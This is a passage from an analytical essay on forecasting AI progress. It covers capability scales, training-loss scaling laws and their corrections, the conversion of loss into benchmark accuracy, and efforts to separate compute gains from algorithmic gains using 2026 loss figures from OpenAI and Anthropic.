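The choice of scale is also partly circular. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts scores to capability with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, partly because benchmark scores tend to follow one as compute grows. If scores are logistic in log compute, then capability measured this way must be linear in log compute. To that extent, the linear trend results from the choice of scale.

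Only part of the pattern comes from the choice of scale. The equation doesn't guarantee that dozens of benchmarks of very different difficulty will fit together on one line. Some findings also hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. If a year of better algorithms raises a score as much as tripling the compute would, it does so on every such scale, because the comparison is between two ways of reaching the same score. Claims about how much compute a given ability needs are therefore more reliable than claims about how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Unfortunately, the question about distant limits is about how much ability compute produces.

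### Tying the scale to something outside the test

One reply to the objection is to measure capability in a quantity that already has meaningful intervals, such as money, human working time or computation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, points out that evaluators have wide freedom in choosing a scale and asks them to justify what a higher score means.

Money is a suitable scale for questions about economic value. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a capability number for each AI model from its benchmark scores and uses it to adjust a price index for quality. The number's zero and unit are arbitrary but don't affect the index, so the result is in terms a buyer can use. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue especially important, because developers can keep multiplying their spending on compute only if revenue keeps up.

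Time horizons are based on human effort, measured in hours. Hours form a ratio scale, but a two-hour task doesn't necessarily demand twice the ability of a one-hour task. The scale measures how much work people could hand over to an AI, which is something definite that they care about. There may be no answer to whether the scale is linear in some deeper quantity called capability.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, defines difficulty in terms of computation instead. The task in his test is to give the next terms of a sequence. He measures the difficulty of finding the pattern as the number of bits needed to describe it to a reference language model that has been given the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to run it. A systematic search through all patterns, simplest first, takes time proportional to 2 raised to this difficulty,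 so each extra bit doubles the search time.

Blind search would therefore achieve logarithmic returns on this scale. It gains 3.3 bits from each tenfold increase in compute, so it would gain about 66 by the +20 mark. The test can certify problems about 190 bits beyond the strongest model that Hernández-Orallo tried. To solve these by the +20 mark, a system would need to learn better ways to search, not just search longer. Across twelve models, ability in bits correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's index. That is encouraging for such different methods, but the sample is small, and the bits still depend on which language model serves as the reference.

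### Scores, spending and human equivalents

The score also depends on how much a user spends running the model, so a measure has to fix either the budget or the score. In a hypothetical optimisation task, a model scores 60 for $100, 70 for $1,000 and 72 for $10,000. Skilled people need $500 of paid time to score 60, $2,000 to score 70 and $10,000 to score 80.

| Measure | Result in the example | Works well when | Fails when |
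|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | 70 at $1,000 | Scores level off at an affordable budget | Scores keep climbing with spending |
| Spending at a fixed score | $100 for a score of 60 | The question is how fast a known ability gets cheaper | The model can't reach the score at any price |
| Human-equivalent spending | $1,000 on the model matches $2,000 on people | Tasks have unlike scores that need a common unit | No person can match the model |
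| Break-even budget | About $2,200 | The model wins at small budgets and people win at large ones | One side wins at every budget |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | People cost 5 times as much at 60, twice as much at 70 | The model wins at every budget | Either side can't reach the score |

The spending needed to reach a fixed score is the cleanest measure of efficiency because it doesn't depend on how the scale's points are spaced. But it can't be used to measure a new ability, since earlier models couldn't reach the score at any cost. A human-equivalent measure can, at least until the model surpasses the best people. For forecasts over many orders of magnitude, human-equivalent measures are therefore the most useful of these for the near part of the range, but may be useless for the far part.

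### Signs of a bad choice

The most common problem is that benchmarks saturate, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Compute grows fivefold a year, so a typical benchmark is informative over only 0.7 to 2.1 orders of magnitude of raw compute. Extending its curve to +11 orders of magnitude means going at least five times as far as the data do.

A ceiling estimated from the data is even less reliable than a real one. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. No model in their data had passed 80%, so the curve levelled off there. For a task that needs five correct answers in a row, that ceiling limits predicted success to 0.8^5, or 33%, however good the model gets.

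Guessing distorts the low end of the scale on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 32.5% on average. A model that knows twice as many scores 40%, which is less than a quarter higher. Subtracting the 25% expected from chance and dividing by the remaining 75% corrects for this, although scores near chance are still mostly noise.

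Human reference points can mislead in a different way. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that even large international school tests underrepresent the world's variation in education, so a "human-level" mark may describe a narrow group of people. Human performance also provides no reference points above the level of the best human.

*The Endless Exam* (2026) has a partial solution for mathematical constructions, where a proof sometimes limits how good an answer can be. A model scores 0 if it only matches a reference construction and 1 if it reaches the proven limit, and between the two its score rises with the logarithm of the construction's size. If the reference has size 100 and the limit is 400, a construction of size 200 scores 0.5. This method doesn't require a human who can solve the problem, but the scale is bounded, so by the theorem of Fogelson and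 colleagues, models with very different amounts of compute will eventually score the same on it.

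## Extending the training-loss curve

To extend the loss curve to the headroom marks, a forecaster needs to know the rate at which loss falls as compute grows and the irreducible loss, which is the floor it approaches. Researchers have measured the rate over several orders of magnitude of compute. The irreducible loss is less certain, and at today's scale it affects the forecast more.

### The Kaplan and Hoffmann fits

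Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither model size nor data held training back, loss followed a power law over eight orders of magnitude of compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is compute and C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

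The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss on text must have one. They also found a contradiction in their equations. Under their recipe, the amount of training text grew only as about C^0.26. That much text would let the loss fall only as about C^-0.03, but the main law has it falling faster, as C^-0.05. The two curves cross near 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, at a loss of about 1.7. They expected the law to fail by that point, and today's largest runs use about a thousand times as much compute.

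Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each weight update, to the length of each run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all lengths, which made short runs look worse than they were. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing each about 3.2 times. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement in small models by changing whether the parameter count includes the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers.

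Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. The fit gave E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against text. At the best split, a 1% bigger model would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text, so aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, which makes N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)), and both penalties shrink in proportion to

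C^(-ab/(a+b))

With Hoffmann's values, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss (everything above the floor) therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, since 2^(1/0.154) is about 90. The millionfold figure was for halving the total loss, so the two figures are consistent. Under Hoffmann's law, no amount of compute could halve a total loss that is already close to the floor of 1.69.

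The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs by reading loss values from the colours of a published chart, and the formula with those constants didn't fit them. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the optimiser had stopped too early. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. This raises the compute exponent to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. The 90-fold figure used above for halving an error rate needs the same correction. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a different collection of web text, which implies a similar exponent of 0.176 and a floor of 1.87.

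Several newer laws compete with this formula, but none has clearly replaced it. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, simulate training as a noisy descent on a simple curved surface, and account for the number of examples in each update as well as model size. Their model predicted losses better than Hoffmann's formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. The largest of those tests took only 6 × 10^19 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about frontier runs. Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the formula with a small neural network that learns the loss surface. This works well between data points, but forecasters have no reason to trust it far beyond them.

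### What remains at each headroom mark

The table starts from 10^27 FLOP and assumes that compute is split ideally between model size and amount of training text, with an unlimited supply of fresh text. It also assumes the training methods of the original experiments, so a model trained today with better algorithms would reach a lower loss with the same compute.

| Compute | Kaplan and colleagues: total loss | Hoffmann and colleagues: loss above a floor of 1.69 | Besiroglu and colleagues: loss above a floor of 1.82 |
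|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.18 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| +3 | 0.83 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| +11 | 0.33 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| +20 | 0.12 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |

Losses measured on different text or with different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable. Still, Kaplan's law predicts a loss today well below both estimated floors, so it has probably already failed. It predicts that total loss will fall by 90% between now and the +20 mark, compared with about 2% under the corrected Hoffmann fit.

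The exponent matters more the further the forecast goes. At +3 orders of magnitude of compute, the reducible loss falls by a factor of 2.9 with an exponent of 0.155 (from Hoffmann's unrounded values) and by a factor of 3.4 with an exponent of 0.178. At +20, the factors are about 1,250 and 3,700.

Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, which is about 70% of the 0.042 that remains above it today. If today's total loss is right, a floor one standard error lower would leave 0.072, and one a standard error higher would leave 0.012. Error in the floor also affects the exponent, because a curve with a lower floor and a slower approach can pass through nearly the same points. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out can make exponents look less than half their real size. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, found that the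 floor could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in how well the curve fitted.

### Poor but predictable scaling

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord uses the term scaling paradox for the contrast between impressive AI progress and these slow curves. Ord defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its loss. Under Kaplan's law, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable when the resources it requires grow faster than about the third power. Ord adds that Hoffmann's curve bends on log-log axes, so its returns are even worse than those of a power law. Ord concludes that the laws are "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

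The arithmetic is right, but the measure makes the returns look unnecessarily poor. A perfect predictor of text would still have a loss of 1.82, so it would score 1/1.82, or 0.55, on Ord's accuracy scale. The corrected formula already gives a model trained with 10^27 FLOP a score of 0.54. This floor on the loss also produces the kind of bend that Ord describes. The loss above the floor falls with an exponent over three times as large as Kaplan's.

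Small differences in loss can also matter. DeepMind tested its recipe by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 (about 1%) below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The 0.042 that remains today is less than twice that 0.026 gap in loss.

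Some replies to Ord dispute what counts as "diminishing returns". The blog post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserves the term for results worse than the known power laws predict, since the laws themselves have always had diminishing returns. Others dispute whether loss is the right measure. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a very expensive query could be worth its price if it crossed a threshold, such as solving an open research problem in one attempt, though its author isn't sure such thresholds exist.

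In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a commenter raised OpenAI's argument that the value of its models grows exponentially along with their cost, since its compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied that this would require revenue to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute, which is implausible for such a messy relationship. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can buy.

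Ord also said he is neutral on whether the loss laws will continue to hold. He predicts that adding chips will do less for practical capabilities, with appreciable slowing from 2027, partly because high-quality text is running out.

### From loss to benchmark accuracy

A forecaster who wants to predict test scores has to convert loss into the chance of a correct answer. Fogelson and colleagues do this by treating an answer as a sequence of tokens that must all be correct.

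Let r be the reducible loss. Because loss is an average negative log-probability, the chance of getting one token right is roughly e^-r. If an answer has T tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is e^-r multiplied by itself T times, or e^(-Tr). Reducible loss follows a power law, r = kC^-γ, where γ is the compute exponent and k is a constant. Therefore

accuracy = exp(−TkC^-γ)

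As compute grows, the quantity in brackets rises from a large negative number toward zero, and accuracy rises from near zero toward one. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-curve known as a Gompertz curve. The curve is steepest when Tr = 1, where accuracy is 1/e, or 37%. With γ = 0.178, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points there, and raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes 7.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

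The next table applies this formula to the corrected losses.

| Compute | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 66% | 2% | Practically 0% |
| +3 | 89% | 30% | 0.0005% |
| +11 | 99.5% | 96% | 63% |
| +20 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Making the answer ten times longer moves the curve 5.6 orders of magnitude to the right. Scores on a benchmark of short answers could therefore have nearly levelled off when scores on a benchmark of long answers have barely started to rise, even though both depend on the same loss curve.

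Taken literally, the last column is wrong for today's models, which often write correct answers of a thousand tokens. Most answers can be worded in many ways, and a model can notice and fix its own mistakes. T is better understood as the number of decisive steps a model must get right, and there is no simple way to count them. Post-training also changes the odds by making a model favour good answers over merely typical text. The derivation explains why scores follow an S-curve in log compute, but it can't show where a particular benchmark falls on that curve.

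### Attainable scores and the MMLU-Pro "wall"

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted benchmark scores directly to pre-training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, mostly of models whose weights anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of compute, which is roughly what a developer could reach with good post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in today's largest runs, the estimated score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

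To test whether these boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training methods seem to account for most of the improvement in mathematics, whereas scores on knowledge tests still increase with model size.

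They only compared models within the same range of compute, to avoid extrapolation. The method is good for estimating what a given budget can achieve now, but it provides no evidence about +11.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, extrapolates by drawing an S-curve for MMLU-Pro through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. On this curve, which levels off near 95%, a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is not the path to artificial general intelligence, for which he uses 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in.

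That conclusion is far too strong for the evidence. An S-curve that starts at zero still has a ceiling, a position and a steepness, and two points can't determine all three. Shukla sets the steepness with an exponent of 0.34, which is Hoffmann's exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is less than half that, because some of the added compute goes to processing more text. Using the parameter exponent in the Gompertz formula makes the score climb from 10% to 90% over 3.9 orders of magnitude of compute instead of 8.7, so the curve flattens much too early. Any percentage score must also flatten as it nears 100, whatever happens to abilities that the test doesn't measure.

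### Extrapolating far beyond the data

Hoffmann's team trained models at fixed compute budgets ranging from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Today's largest runs are 5.5 orders of magnitude above that range, and the +20 mark is 25.5 orders of magnitude above it.

Much shorter extrapolations can fail. When Li and Maddison fitted Hoffmann's formula to only the lower-compute runs in the original data, its predictions became noticeably worse across a 50-fold gap in compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for every version of the formula that fitted each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the version the standard procedure produces. When they extended these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run (about 2.5 orders of magnitude), the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data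 set.

Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit, but a better search wouldn't remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible that still differed by a factor of 75. A forecast for +3 should therefore come with a wide range. The loss table's figures for +11 and +20 are only what the formula implies and shouldn't be read as measurements with error bars.

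A theory of why loss follows a power law might justify longer extrapolations. In one family of theories, it comes from power laws in the data. A word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its frequency rank, and the same may be true of many other patterns in language. A model that learns common patterns first would then gain less from each new one, and the combined frequency of the patterns it hasn't learned yet would shrink as a power law. Some versions treat the patterns as separate skills. Others, such as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), derive Hoffmann's formula from the strengths of statistical dependencies in the training tasks.

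Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. They trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points, where neither the network nor the walks contained any power law. Loss fell as a power of model size and of the amount of data, with exponents around 1.0 and 0.75, much larger than those for language. The shape of the curve may therefore be quite general, while its steepness depends on what the model is learning. None of these results shows how far the law for language extends. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating it as a local empirical model, since different training regimes can have different slopes.

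### Running out of text

Hoffmann's formula also assumes a supply of new text that grows with compute. On the corrected fit, the best model at 10^27 FLOP would train on about 50 trillion tokens. That rises to 1.5 × 10^15 tokens with 3 more orders of magnitude of compute, 1.2 × 10^19 with 11 more and 3 × 10^23 with 20 more. If eight billion people each wrote 10,000 tokens a day, writing enough text would take about 400 years for 11 more orders of magnitude and nearly ten million years for 20.

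If text stopped at 50 trillion tokens, developers could still make models bigger, but only the model-size penalty would shrink. Even an infinitely large model would have a data penalty of 0.020, about half of today's reducible loss. This estimate may be too optimistic, because *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, whereas Hoffmann's formula gives both the same penalty. The paper proposes a formula that combines the two penalties, so that the benefit of a larger model depends on how much text it has.

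Developers can train on the same text several times, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that Hoffmann's law assumes the model sees each token only once. They can also train on text written by other models, or on images and video. Any of these could sustain progress, but the fitted constants would no longer apply, so the forecaster would need to fit a new curve.

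### Average text and the tasks that matter

Moderate changes in the type of text cause few problems. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as web pages, and the losses fell together, separated by a roughly constant gap. The larger problem is that average loss weights every token equally, while the tasks people care about may depend on a few rare tokens.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the key step in a difficult argument, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, so it nearly always misses the step. A better model that gives the correct token a probability of 99% would nearly always find it. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average loss across all text falls by only 0.00046. This is about as much as the average loss can still fall beyond the +11 mark, according to the corrected fit.

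## Separating the effect of compute from that of better algorithms

A scaling law describes models that differ in compute but share the same training methods, whereas models released in different years differ in both compute and methods. Between 2023 and 2026, developers increased training compute, redesigned their networks, improved their training text and taught models to reason at length. A forecaster who credits all of the progress to compute will expect too much from the next tenfold increase in compute.

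Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and often much less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of those models advanced the frontier of capability, even though Grok 4 had taken at least five times as much compute a year earlier. A plot of capability against raw training compute would therefore slope downward over that period.

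### The accounting identity

In logarithms, effective compute is a sum, where C is raw compute and A is the efficiency factor, equal to 1 in the base year:

log C_eff = log C + log A

Suppose raw compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by h, and each order of magnitude of effective compute adds β points on some capability scale. Capability then rises by β(g + h) points a year.

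A forecaster can observe the yearly gain and estimate g from records of training runs, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, β and h. More years of data don't help if compute and efficiency both grow steadily, because they then rise together and any division of the gain between them fits the data equally well. To separate the two effects, researchers need models from the same date trained with different amounts of compute, or a comparison of old and new methods at the same compute.

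Estimates of h vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. The 2.8-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed corresponds to a halving every eight months. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains.

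The table applies different values of h to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year. Training compute is assumed to grow fivefold a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute's share of growth in effective compute | Index points per tenfold increase in raw compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24 |
| 2.8-fold | 61% | 14 |
| 10-fold | 41% | 10 |

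The same trend is therefore consistent with returns to compute that differ by a factor of 2.4, and all of this uncertainty also applies to the +11 and +20 marks.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers years before reasoning models appeared, when extra compute contributed more than better algorithms. The balance may since have reversed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress now dominates. 机器之心 reports that he even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some of what is counted in the identity as better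 algorithms is therefore a return to compute used outside the final run.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

The identity is simplest if A depends only on the date. But A also depends on C when new methods help large runs more than small ones, as the Transformer did in the experiment that Epoch AI cited.

Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a network design that uses only some of its parts for each token. The design might cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. If the gain follows a power law between those points, each tenfold increase in raw compute multiplies the gain by about 1.3, and so raises effective compute by 1.11 orders of magnitude. If that pattern continued over 11 orders of magnitude of raw compute, it would add 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective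 compute that a fixed multiplier leaves out.

Scale dependence also matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. In many models, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and peters out if it is below 1. Past estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing quickly. If part of the gains from new algorithms depended on that growth, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing.

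Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small, because of how companies probably measure progress. In his example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its scaling curve shows that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute would be 2.5-fold.

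| Order in which the company makes the changes | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute | Total gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute, then new algorithms | 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| New algorithms, then more compute | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |

When the company holds compute fixed, the logarithm of the gain from algorithms is about a quarter smaller, so r would also fall by about a quarter. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months. That would shrink the correction further, because it depends on the product of how much compute grows and how many new algorithms arrive, and both are small over a short interval. A comparison that spans a decade could badly overstate the gain from algorithms.

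The second row is more useful for the headroom marks because it shows what extra compute adds once a developer has the new algorithms. In that row, tripling raw compute is worth a fourfold increase.

### OpenAI's loss figures

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how hard it is in practice to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They cover 13 base models (models after pre-training but before reinforcement learning), all tested on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models then improved little until 2026, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, at 0.876. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 that November, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

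Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That further drop is only about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but a drop of a given size could matter more as the loss nears its irreducible level. If the irreducible loss on this code were 0.5, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed 16% of the loss above that level, while a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27%.

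Cotra and Denain first estimated that the decline after February 2026 was about seven times as fast as before. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that published their analysis, now estimates four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Scaling laws would lead a forecaster to expect a slowdown instead. If effective compute grows steadily, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. Rearranging the law gives the growth in effective compute that a given drop requires:

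orders of magnitude per year = (yearly drop in loss) / (2.3 × γ × (L − E))

Here L is the current loss, E is the floor and γ is the compute exponent. The next table uses γ = 0.178 from the corrected Hoffmann fit, the yearly drops of 0.022 and 0.156 that Cotra and Denain first reported, and typical losses of 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth after |
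|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.6-fold | 170-fold |

With a floor of 0.5, the later rate is unremarkable, since fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms would produce it. The earlier rate is odd, because 1.4-fold a year is far below the growth of the industry's largest runs. With a floor of 0.65, the later rate would be extraordinary as well. The calculation can't show which reading is right, because OpenAI hasn't published a floor and the exponent comes from web text rather than code. But the break could reflect unusually slow progress in 2024 and 2025 as much as fast progress in 2026.

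### Delayed scale-ups and accumulated research

OpenAI's history makes the slow-start reading plausible. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve.

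gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another one. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then scaled up quickly with chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

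If gw is right, the fast decline in loss is temporary. Once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips, loss should fall only as fast as new research and new hardware allow. This explanation doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because OpenAI was drawing on both spare chips and unused ideas.

### AI help with research

A second explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. The main evidence comes from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations,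 and METR and Anthropic researchers were quite unsure how to combine it.

Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), takes the assessment as evidence that extra research labour can roughly double the speed of progress before a shortage of compute for experiments limits it. He thinks such a shortage could still appear later, especially if many new algorithms only work at larger scales. He also attributes part of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which allowed more progress for the same research effort.

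Reinforcement learning may account for more than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the Capabilities Index nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In late 2026, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that this was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but showed a similar one in late 2025, so each company's rate doubled once, at different times. If AI help had come on top of reinforcement learning, one might expect some company to have sped up twice, to about four times its original rate. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

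This is a serious alternative to AI help as the explanation for Anthropic's index scores. It explains much less of OpenAI's loss figures, because OpenAI measured the loss before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning could lower that loss only indirectly, for example if stronger models wrote better training text for their successors.

### Tokenizers and test data

Measurement error could also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer fits 5% more text into each token, an equally good model will have a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and the improvement would be about 0.05 rather than almost nothing. This error would make the loss curve look too flat in 2023 and 2024, but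 it couldn't cause a sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again then.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but concedes that it is possible and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov links another criticism to a post by Ord. Developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text. Raschka suspects that some pre-training gains come from decisions such as how much code to include.

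To check how much the choice of text matters, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight base models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main results barely depended on which one he used. This makes the use of code less worrying in general, but he did not test OpenAI's models or the sample it used.

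### Anthropic's curve, and gains that loss misses

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check because they come from another company and different text. The two companies also use different units, so only the shape of the curve is comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.243 for Claude Opus 5.5 by September 2026, or about 0.023 a year.

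The steeper part of the curve consists mostly of unreleased models, with losses of 0.238 in August 2026, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. That is a fall of about 0.05 a year, but three models in three months are weak evidence of a new trend. Companies also tend to hold a model for a while before releasing it, so a line that runs from released models to internal ones looks too steep at the end. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's internal model out of their fit.

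Techkoll reports that in METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI.

Kaplan published the losses to argue that loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

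| Model | Pre-training loss, in the company's own units | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
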